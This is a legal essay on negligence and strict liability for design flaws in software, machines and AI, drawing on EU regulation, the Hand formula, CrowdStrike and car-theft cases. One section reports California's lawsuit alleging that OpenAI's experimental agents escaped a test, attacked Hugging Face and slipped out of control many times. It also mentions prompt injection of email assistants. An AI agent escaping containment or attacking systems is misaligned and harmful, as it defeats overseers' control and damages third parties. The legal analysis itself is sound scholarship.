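*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies to the robot. The directive it replaces already required control systems to withstand external influences. Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III adds that they must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. RISE's *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity* presents this addition as clarifying a basic requirement that remains in place.

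The words "reasonably foreseeable" fit the weak version of the common answer about blame. But the same section requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them, which is close to the strong version. This requirement is softened elsewhere in the annex. If the state of the art puts some of the annex's objectives out of reach, the designer must come as close to them as possible. A machine that breaches the regulation is an unlawful product, which is a different finding from negligence.

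Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their designers need measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. That wording seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent. Solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but the article sets no numerical thresholds. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

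The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other hardware and software that can connect to a network, though cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. Companies must sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", protect commands against manipulation, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and design the product so that a successful attack does less damage. The last two duties apply even if nobody anticipated the particular attack.

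Because of the word "exploitable", a company that sold a product containing PHP's memory-limit problem could have argued until August 2026 that the vulnerability was known but not known to be exploitable. In effect, this part of the Act follows lc's rule.

Several of these rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It also took machines out of the main part of the Act, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

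| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Applies to all new vehicles in the EU |
| Section 524B (US medical devices) | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act, duty to report | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design duties | From 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements for machines | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
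| AI Act, Article 15, for listed uses such as recruitment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for AI in other regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The dates for machinery come from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and those for the Cyber Resilience Act from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

A robot sold in Europe this month falls under the older machinery directive, which doesn't mention malicious attempts. Its maker must still report any actively exploited vulnerability and any severe security incident, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. This duty covers old products, including those the maker no longer supports, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that companies don't have to search them for flaws. The Act's design duties will generally apply to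 a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A factory may keep a robot for fifteen years, so machines designed without these rules will be at work into the 2040s.

### What the robot's designer has to write down

Suppose the company will start selling its robot in January 2028, when the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply in full. Between them, and with IEC 61508 or a similar standard for the stop, the designer has to produce at least the following:

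- **Intended use and misuse.** The instructions must describe what the robot is for and warn against misuse "that experience has shown might occur", such as reaching past the scanner to free a jammed part.
- **The limits of each safety function.** Here, the arm stops when a person comes within two metres, and nobody can change that distance in a way that creates a hazard.
- **The reliability of the stop.** The designer records the SIL, the reasons for choosing it and the calculation for the hardware.
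- **An assessment of cybersecurity risks.** This is close to a threat model. It must also explain how each of the Act's security requirements applies to the robot.
- **The architecture.** Drawings and descriptions show how the software components fit together, so a reader can see whether a message from the network can reach the part that stops the arm.
- **A list of software components**, including those from other suppliers.
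- **Plans for handling vulnerabilities.** These include an address for reports, a secure way to send out updates, and the reasons for the length of the support period.
- **Test reports**, and a list of the standards that the company followed. Where it didn't follow one, it describes what it did instead.

The company must keep the cybersecurity file for ten years after the robot goes on sale, or for the support period if that is longer. The robot itself must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety-software versions going back five years. If the scanner uses machine learning to recognise people, the company can't approve this safety component by itself and must have an outside body assess it, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

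An inspector can trace a bad input through this file, such as an order from someone on the factory network for the arm to move at full speed while a worker is standing next to it. The risk assessment should mention this command, the architecture should show that the stop overrides it, and the test report should record what happened when a tester sent it. If any of these is missing, the inspector can find the gap before anyone gets hurt.

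The Cyber Resilience Act's simplest procedure lets a manufacturer check its own product, without an outside inspector, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that it complies. The Act requires stricter checks for some products it lists as important or critical, such as firewalls and smart door locks, but an ordinary industrial robot isn't on those lists.

### Does compliance show care?

A company that has honestly produced all these documents has taken many of the precautions that careful engineers recommend. It has listed the channels, named the harms and tested the limits. Breaking a specific duty is fairly good evidence of carelessness, because somebody had already written the precaution down.

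Compliance is weaker evidence of care. The safety assessment behind Flight 72 met the standards of its time but missed the flaw. Even a long risk assessment can omit the one command that causes a dangerous failure, and an assessor who hasn't thought of that command either will approve it. Most of the duties also contain a word such as "appropriate" or "adequate", so whoever reads the file must judge what is enough. Courts decide how much weight compliance gets in a lawsuit.

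In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey makes a similar complaint about existing frameworks for developing secure software. He argues that they describe a process, but liability should begin with the product. A team can complete every review a framework requires and still ship a product with the same password built into every unit.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Dempsey, who works on cyber policy at Stanford, thinks every branch of law that might cover bad software leads to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes that Congress answer it with a fixed minimum, or *floor*, and a *safe harbour*, meaning conditions under which a developer can't be liable. Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, describes the result as three groups of flaws:

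1. **Easy flaws that the developer should have found and fixed.** These fall below the floor. Dempsey would draw on the list of common software weaknesses that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps under a US government contract. According to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, a regulator would base the floor on flaws that are common and that attackers routinely exploit.
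2. **Flaws so hard to find that nobody could reasonably expect the developer to find them.** A developer who had followed a recognised process for secure development would be safe from liability for these.
3. **Flaws in between**, which need a case-by-case judgement.

MITRE's list includes format string bugs, like the one in the iPhone's Wi-Fi program, and reading past the end of a table, as the lift controller does with floor 99. Both would be natural candidates for the regulatory floor. If a regulator included them, a product with either flaw would be substandard however carefully the developer had worked. For the flaws it covered, such a rule would come close to the strong version of the common answer, although the developer wouldn't necessarily be considered negligent.

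This is harsh on a developer who made one slip, but developers would know in advance which flaws they had to remove, and many could search for them automatically. An injured person would only have to show that the flaw existed and caused the harm. Musser (2025) reports that many people fear unpredictable liability if judges and juries have to define software quality for themselves. A clear list would remove much of that uncertainty. The safe harbour allows for flaws that survive good work. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, also start from the premise that software will never be perfect.

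An article on the legal website Lawfare predicts that the safe harbour would also lead developers to adopt good practices, because doing so would guarantee them freedom from liability. It points to American copyright law, under which nearly all online services remove infringing material on request to keep their immunity.

But Dempsey's safe harbour depends on process, which he considers too weak a basis for the floor. Someone hurt by a subtle flaw would have no claim if the developer had followed the steps, even if a better team would have caught the flaw. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, rejects lawsuits as the main remedy. He would make companies disclose how they develop software, so that customers can judge it. That could work for a government department with its own security staff, but a patient choosing an insulin pump would get little from the disclosure.

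The EU already has a limited safe harbour. If a product meets a standard that the EU has officially recognised for a regulation, authorities presume that it meets the requirements of that regulation that the standard covers. This presumption applies to whether the product may be sold, and claims for compensation fall under separate rules such as the Product Liability Directive.

### Checklists and attackers

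Critics of fixed rules usually object that attackers change their methods faster than committees can write standards. The European timetable partly supports this objection. According to KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, standards bodies planned to vote on around 40 proposals for the Cyber Resilience Act in 2025 alone. Yet the European Commission doesn't expect some of the standards until 30 October 2027, six weeks before companies must comply. The AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, although Willison had been writing about it since 2022.

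A fixed list can even do harm if a company spends all its security budget on the listed flaws, because attackers can read the list too and will look for flaws that aren't on it.

Standards lag behind research, but old flaws remain common, as repeated fuzzing of Unix programs showed. Checking against a list of known flaws that was ten years out of date would have caught the iPhone's Wi-Fi bug. The lag is therefore a poor argument against minimum standards, since they can still prohibit well-known mistakes.

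It is a much better argument against a permanent safe harbour. Broad duties such as "reduce the impact of an incident" don't go out of date, but they are harder to check than a precise list, which ages quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by requiring outside assessors to follow the state of the art and decide whether to investigate when an approved design may no longer meet the requirements. Similarly, a developer who receives a credible report of a dangerous flaw could lose the safe harbour's protection for that flaw unless they repair it or limit the damage within a reasonable time. PHP's developers, who faced a known problem with no safe repair, would then have had to show what else they did during those two years.

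## How a court decides whether a design was negligent

Dempsey's floor and safe harbour are only proposals, so claimants still have to argue a designer's negligence case by case. In the United States a jury usually decides whether the designer took reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the designer owed them care, that the harm was foreseeable, that the designer left out a precaution worth its cost, and that this precaution would have prevented the harm.

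### Duty and foreseeability

Duty is easy to establish when a machine injures someone. A lift's maker owes a duty of care to everyone who rides in it, even those who bought nothing from the maker. Duty is much harder to establish when the claimant lost only money, as the airlines did when NATS's flight-planning software failed in 2023. English and American courts usually reject such claims, because one mistake can cost thousands of businesses money and the designer's liability would have no clear limit. But in 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss claims that Cloudflare had been negligent in issuing and managing access keys for BadgerDAO, a cryptocurrency platform.

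To decide whether a harm was foreseeable, courts describe it fairly broadly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, the vapour exploded, and one boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have predicted the explosion, because anyone could foresee that a paraffin lamp might burn a child. By the same reasoning, it is enough that the lift's maker could foresee a wrong floor number sending the car into the roof, even if it couldn't predict the number 99.

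A harm can be foreseeable but still too unlikely to require precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman on the road outside. Balls had reached the road about six times in 30 years, so the club knew it could happen, but the House of Lords decided the risk was too small to require a higher fence.

### The Hand formula

The best-known way to weigh a risk against a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, decided in 1947. Three years earlier, a tug's crew in New York harbour had rearranged the ropes holding a group of barges, which then broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before. If he had been on board, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have pumped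 out the water. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the owner's compensation.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that barges moved constantly in a crowded wartime harbour, and concluded that the owner should have kept somebody on board during working hours. Courts rarely use figures today either, and judges normally tell jurors only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. English judges weigh the same factors without a formula.

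A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so a court should compare its added burden with the *reduction* in expected loss. The burden, B, includes more than money. If quarantining a flight plan sometimes left a controller without data about an aircraft, that danger would count as part of B.

### The formula applied to the flight-planning failure

NATS's failure shows how the arithmetic works. The software had been in service for about five years and had failed in this way once. At £75m to £100m per failure, the expected loss was £15m to £20m a year. No court has found the design negligent, and if the airlines had sued, they might well have lost on whether NATS owed them a duty of care.

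Nobody has published the cost of a filter that sets bad plans aside. If it had cost £1m a year, including upkeep, and prevented 90% of the loss, it would have saved £13.5m to £18m a year, and leaving it out would look negligent. The case for the 200 extra staff, at £10.75m a year, is much less clear. If they had prevented half the loss, they would have saved £7.5m to £10m, less than they cost. If they had prevented 80%, they would have saved £12m to £16m, and not hiring them would be negligent under the formula.

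The figure of one failure in five years is open to argument. The 2018 version of the software could handle the plan, and the version that failed had been running for only about two years. One failure in two years would make the expected loss £37.5m to £50m a year. A single event is also very little evidence of the true rate. For one failure in five years, standard statistics for rare events give a 95% confidence interval from about one failure in 200 years to slightly more than one a year.

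### Hindsight and attackers

Courts see only the systems that failed, which makes failures look more likely than they were. Suppose 100 companies each run a system that fails once in 500 years. Over five years, about one company will have a failure. A court that looks at that company alone would see one failure in five years, a rate 100 times too high. At the true rate, a failure costing £75m to £100m means an expected loss of £150,000 to £200,000 a year, so spending £1m a year to prevent it would not be worthwhile.

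People also misjudge probabilities once they know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave volunteers evidence about a city's flood precautions. Three quarters of those who had to decide beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify spending more. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to spend more. An attempt to correct this bias made no significant difference.

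A designer who argues that the danger was clear only in hindsight should therefore be able to show a reasoned estimate of the risk made before the accident. NATS would have had trouble relying on its clean record alone, because its own design document had covered duplicate codes.

The probability changes again once someone who wants to cause harm learns of the flaw. The system that fails by accident once in 500 years has an expected loss of £150,000 a year. If a researcher publishes the input that stops it, and there is a one in ten chance each year that someone will use it, the expected loss rises to more than £7.5m a year. The £1m filter, which was a waste of money before, is now plainly worth buying. A designer's duty can therefore grow even though the design hasn't changed, so the date on which the designer learned of the flaw becomes important evidence.

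### Custom, professional opinion and regulations

Designers often defend themselves by pointing out that everyone else in their industry does the same. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs sailing up the American east coast in March 1928 each lost a barge full of coal in a gale. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Receivers were reliable and cheap, but few tug companies supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

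Industry custom is useful evidence, since a precaution that nobody takes may be impractical. But a company that releases a program that doesn't check the length of its input can't win just by showing that its competitors' programs don't check either.

English law gives professionals more leeway. In 1954, John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors had given him no muscle relaxant and hardly restrained him. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. Courts have since applied this test to other professions, including engineering. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the experts' opinion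 must have a logical basis.

Under *Bolam*, a software engineer who left out a precaution could call respected colleagues to testify that they would have left it out too. Such testimony would help with a disputed choice, such as using the same software in a backup, but few respected engineers would defend leaving out a length check. American courts have mostly declined to treat programming as a profession with its own standard of care, so *The T.J. Hooper* is the better guide in the United States.

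The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats a product that violates a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risk the regulation was meant to reduce. Compliance is only evidence in the designer's favour, and a jury may still decide that the regulation was too lax.

### Finding a better design

An American claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design, and the same evidence helps to prove negligence. Under the Restatement, an expert can testify that the maker could have adopted the alternative when it sold the product, and the claimant doesn't need to build a prototype. The expert must consider the safety of the whole product, since a change that removes one danger may add another, as the 1991 repair to the A330's software did.

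The best alternative design for a claimant to cite is one that already existed. If somebody had died because of NATS's failure, the claimant's lawyers would have wanted to cite the supplier's 2018 version. Repairs made after an accident are less useful as evidence. American federal courts don't admit them as proof of negligence or a defect, because companies might then put off repairs. A claimant may still use them to show that a repair was feasible, if the company disputes that.

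If an email assistant follows instructions in strangers' emails, the claimant could point to CaMeL as an alternative design. CaMeL separates planning from reading, which makes it modestly less useful. The company would answer that CaMeL is a different product because it handles open-ended requests poorly. A jury would have to decide how much the ability to handle those requests is worth, which is much harder than estimating the cost of a line of code in a lift.

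### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure in July 2024 raised nearly all of these questions. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike often sends out small data files that describe new things to look for, without changing the program itself.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of description to Falcon. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the program on customers' computers expected 20 input fields, but the file sent out on 19 July provided 21. Earlier files had caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never needed to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the 21st item of a 20-item list and read memory beyond the end. The lift controller had almost exactly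 the same fault, with a list of the same length.

Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, where an error of this kind stops the whole computer. When the computers restarted, many loaded the same file and crashed again, and technicians had to delete it by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than 8 million computers, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*.

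CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists a missing bounds check among its findings. The check would have compared the position with the length of the list. The company had tested the new feature, but none of the test files had triggered the fault. An automatic checker passed the July file because it was based on the wrong assumption that the program would receive 21 values. Techzine reports that CrowdStrike had been sending such updates to all users at once and would now release them gradually. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike also finished a tool that counts the fields, and it was using the tool eight days later.

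Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550m, partly offset by $50m saved on fuel, Gizmodo reports. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged release. Its claims include gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even the slight care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. Gross negligence is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, but courts in many states won't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for it.

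On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue this claim and one for computer trespass. She pointed to Delta's specific allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike was negligent. A Georgia court can dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain the claimant could not win, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The companies' contract will probably limit any damages to single-digit millions, according to the same article.

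Delta's argument about testing is strong under the Hand formula. If only one update in 10,000 contains an error this bad, Delta's net loss of $500m alone averages $50,000 per update, while running the file on one computer takes a few minutes. A staged release leaves customers who wait for an update exposed to the attack it describes. But if CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the computers and watched them for an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. It is less clear that the company took no care at all. It tested the feature and checked the file, though badly, and a jury might call that ordinary negligence.

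The companies also dispute causation. CrowdStrike sued Delta on the same day that Delta sued it, and blames Delta's negligence for the excessive cancellations and delays, Security Management reports. Delta was by far the hardest hit American airline, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft say it recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it refused offers of help. If a jury agrees, CrowdStrike might be responsible for the crash but not for all the cancellations and delays that followed.

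Delta's suit is still undecided. CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 describes it as in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. A federal court in Texas dismissed a suit by passengers for negligence and public nuisance before it reached discovery. The court ruled in June 2025 that the law deregulating American airlines overrides state-law claims about airline services, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026.

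### California's suit against OpenAI

CrowdStrike's program did the same thing every time it read the bad file, but the developer of an AI agent often can't predict what the agent will do. A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 may show how much that matters. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

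California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, yet removed safeguards for the tests and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

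As in *Hughes*, it would be enough for OpenAI to have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it did not predict which agents would attack whom. California also reports that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents help prove foreseeability only if they happened before the attack, though later ones might show that the company was slow to respond.

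OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. He added that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second point would be a weak defence to negligence. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a failing is not excused because it is common, and if every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it showed that the other labs took the same precautions and that nobody knew of better ones.

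However, California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance (a condition that harms the community at large), not for negligence. It wants court orders and civil penalties. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding how much care an AI developer owes to the people its agents might harm.

### Negligence or strict liability for AI

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still forming, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which reports Calo's view. Calo still expects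 negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Claimants may not need to explain how the model works. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could reasonably infer fault from the event alone. Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse and hit a man in the street, and the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

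Negligence law comes closest to treating a dangerous failure as proof of negligent design when it lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. A lift that crashes into the roof because someone requested floor 99 is a good candidate for this inference. But the inference applies only to accidents that seldom happen without carelessness, and the designer can rebut it. It would be a poor fit for a lift that goes out of control only when the request for 99 arrives in the same millisecond as a sensor reset, or for a model fooled by one carefully written email, since careful developers' models get fooled too.

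Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, takes that last fact as a reason for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. American law already applies strict liability to *ultrahazardous* activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates a risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove. Under strict liability, juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires, and AI companies could not leave others to pay for their accidents. The developer would pay whenever a triggering input did harm, as a supporter of the strong version would want, without having to be found careless.

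Porcaro admits that the argument is no "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly threatened data. The doctrine also generally excludes activities in common use. Language models are now very widely used, but running hundreds of experimental agents with their safeguards removed is uncommon. The proposal seems more convincing for that activity than for advanced AI as a whole, since an assistant that only displays summaries on a screen has little in common with dynamite.

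Negligence and strict liability encourage fairly similar precautions. A company facing an expected loss of £15m a year will buy a £1m filter under either rule. But when no worthwhile precaution would have prevented an accident, strict liability makes the company pay instead of the victim, which also gives the company a reason to ask whether it should run the system at all.

### Foreseeing a system that nobody can predict

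If courts keep to negligence, a developer's natural defence is that nobody could have predicted what the model did. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane accepts that people can't be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct. Lawyers developed the idea of foreseeability around human conduct, which we predict fairly well because we have so much in common. Developers could learn to foresee more by studying their models, but they currently have little incentive to.

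Rane would judge each party by what it knew, or could have found out, about the system's tendencies. A developer knows that its models sometimes behave unexpectedly, while most customers don't. The developer can also measure how often emails fool its assistant, even if it can't predict which ones will, so the product's unpredictability is foreseeable. Rane would have courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in that particular use, and whether a person can override it.

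A developer can still be to blame when a person is able to override its system. Rane cites the lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver and one third to Tesla, so it was at least partly persuaded, although Rane considers it unconvinced.

Judging developers only by what they know puts a company that tests its model thoroughly at a disadvantage, because the tests produce written proof that it knew of the dangers, while a company that tests nothing has no such record. The law usually addresses this by also holding designers responsible for what they should have known. Rane would go further and presume that AI behaves unpredictably, but would let developers rebut this with published tests carried out by independent parties on the full range of real uses.

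## Who answers when an attacker supplied the input

If somebody sent the harmful input on purpose, the designer can also argue in defence that the criminal caused the harm by choosing to send it. Suppose a man with a grudge against the landlord learns what the number 99 does to the lift. He sends it over the network, and a passenger breaks her leg. She would rather sue the lift's maker, because the man has no money and the police may never find him.

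The man and the maker both caused the injury in fact, because it would not have happened if the man had not sent his message or if the maker had included the missing check. The dispute is about legal causation, which here means whether the man's crime relieves the maker of responsibility.

### When a crime excuses the designer

In American law, an *intervening act* is an event that follows the defendant's carelessness and helps to cause the harm. It is called a *superseding cause* if it relieves the defendant of liability. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which preceded the one courts use for design defects, treats a deliberate crime as a superseding cause unless the defendant should have realised that the carelessness would give someone an opportunity to commit such a crime (section 448).

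Section 449, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in *Qualitee Moshi v. Kia Motors Am., Inc* (2025), is more important for designers. If the crime is "one of the hazards" that made the defendant careless, it doesn't excuse the defendant. A builder who leaves loose bricks on the pavement is careless because people may trip over them, so the builder isn't liable if a passer-by throws one through a window. But a company that sells a safe that any key will open can't blame the burglar, because people buy safes to protect against burglary.

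The lift's maker is more like the safe company. Leaving out the check is careless because a wrong number can send the car into the roof, whether someone enters it by mistake or out of malice. As the Sixth Circuit notes, Ohio's courts have held that a lift manufacturer may be liable even though a vandal had tampered with the lift.

Some flaws are so obscure that no accident would trigger them, so the only reason to guard against them is that an attacker might find them. If the maker was careless about such a flaw, it was careless about attackers, so it can't use the attack as an excuse. The maker would do better to argue that it had no duty to guard against attackers, or that nobody could reasonably have expected this attack.

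### The fertiliser in the World Trade Center bomb

That argument succeeded in a case about the bomb that killed six people in the garage under New York's World Trade Center on 26 February 1993. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued the companies that had allegedly made the two fertilisers in the bomb, arguing that they should have sold fertiliser that doesn't explode. An inventor had patented an additive for one of the two in 1968. The additive cost very little, and since 1985 anyone could use the process free of charge. Britain and Ireland had required less explosive fertiliser since the early 1970s.

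The precaution was cheap and the industry knew about it, but the courts dismissed the suit without a trial. The Third Circuit's *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999) gives several reasons:

- The fertiliser was safe until the bombers mixed it with other chemicals. The maker of a safe raw material has no duty to stop a buyer from turning it into something dangerous.
- Manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal use that is "entirely foreign to the purpose" of the product.
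- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the bombing. There had been one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one bombing in the United States almost 30 years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad.
- The terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation.

The third reason, that the bombing was not foreseeable, is the weakest. The court treated the makers' alleged knowledge of earlier bombs as irrelevant because, under New Jersey law, the test is what the industry's general experience would lead a reasonable maker to expect. It also relied on a similar ruling about the Oklahoma City bombing, which happened two years after the one in New York and was therefore easier to foresee. Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that the lack of foreseeability was "a slender and temporal reed" on which to rest both rulings. He thought that experience might in time create new duties for manufacturers.

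In New York, though, a manufacturer may not be liable even if the crime was foreseeable. The Third Circuit cites *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), in which a customer died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and returned them to a shop's shelves. The same thing had happened four years earlier, and the claimant argued that solid tablets would have been harder to poison. The court held that manufacturers had no duty to design their products to "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering".

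### Cars that were easy to steal

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold 25 models in the United States without an *immobiliser*, a device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. Teenagers posted videos showing how to start these cars with household items, often in under a minute. In Milwaukee, thefts of the two makes rose nearly eightfold between 2020 and 2021.

Immobilisers cost about $170 per car, according to the claimants. By the Hand formula, fitting them would be worthwhile if they prevented one loss of $17,000 for every hundred cars. By 2015, 96% of other companies' cars had them, compared with 26% of Hyundais and Kias. Hyundai and Kia fitted them to the same models in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*.

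People hit by stolen cars have a harder case than the cars' owners, because the thief committed two wrongs between the design and the injury, first stealing the car and then driving it recklessly. In one of the two cases in *Moshi*, a 15-year-old stole a Kia and killed another driver, Matthew Moshi, while fleeing the police. In the other, a 16-year-old in a stolen Hyundai seriously injured Donald Strench. The trial court dismissed both claims. Ohio's supreme court had decided in 1964 and again in 1985 that a car owner who leaves the key in the ignition is not liable for the thief's crash.

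In September 2025 two of the three appeal judges revived the claims about the design and the lack of warnings. They held that a manufacturer must know more about the dangers of its cars than an ordinary owner does. The purpose of the federal theft-protection standard, now more than 50 years old, is to "reduce the incidence of crashes resulting from theft". Regulators introduced it citing evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. A jury could therefore find that crashes were among the hazards that made the design defective, in which case the thief's conduct would not excuse the manufacturer under section 449.

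Hyundai and Kia argued that nobody could have foreseen the social media craze. The judges thought the craze helped neither side. It started years after the companies made these cars, so they could not have taken it as a warning, but a manufacturer doesn't need to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. This applies the reasoning of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* to a crime.

Judge Murphy dissented. He read Ohio's rule about keys as a policy choice not to hold people liable for thieves' driving, even when they could foresee it. He also thought that federal judges should not expand a state's law before its own courts do. In his view, the missing immobiliser was "merely a condition" that the thief exploited. A missing immobiliser doesn't make anyone drive badly, but the federal standard was meant to reduce crashes by reducing thefts, which is a good reason to treat the crashes as part of the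 risk.

### Did the carmakers owe the cities anything?

Seventeen cities and towns also sued over their losses from the thefts, such as police time. Hyundai and Kia replied that people generally have no duty to control criminals unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The cities answered that they only wanted careful design, "before car thieves ever come into the picture". In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described both arguments without choosing between them.

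*Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the same judges let negligence claims under Ohio and Wisconsin law proceed. A week earlier, however, the trial court had held that an Ohio product liability statute bars the Ohio cities' negligence claims (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*). One of the appeal judges would have stopped all the cities' claims because she thought they were overridden by the federal theft standard, which had helped the claimants in *Moshi*.

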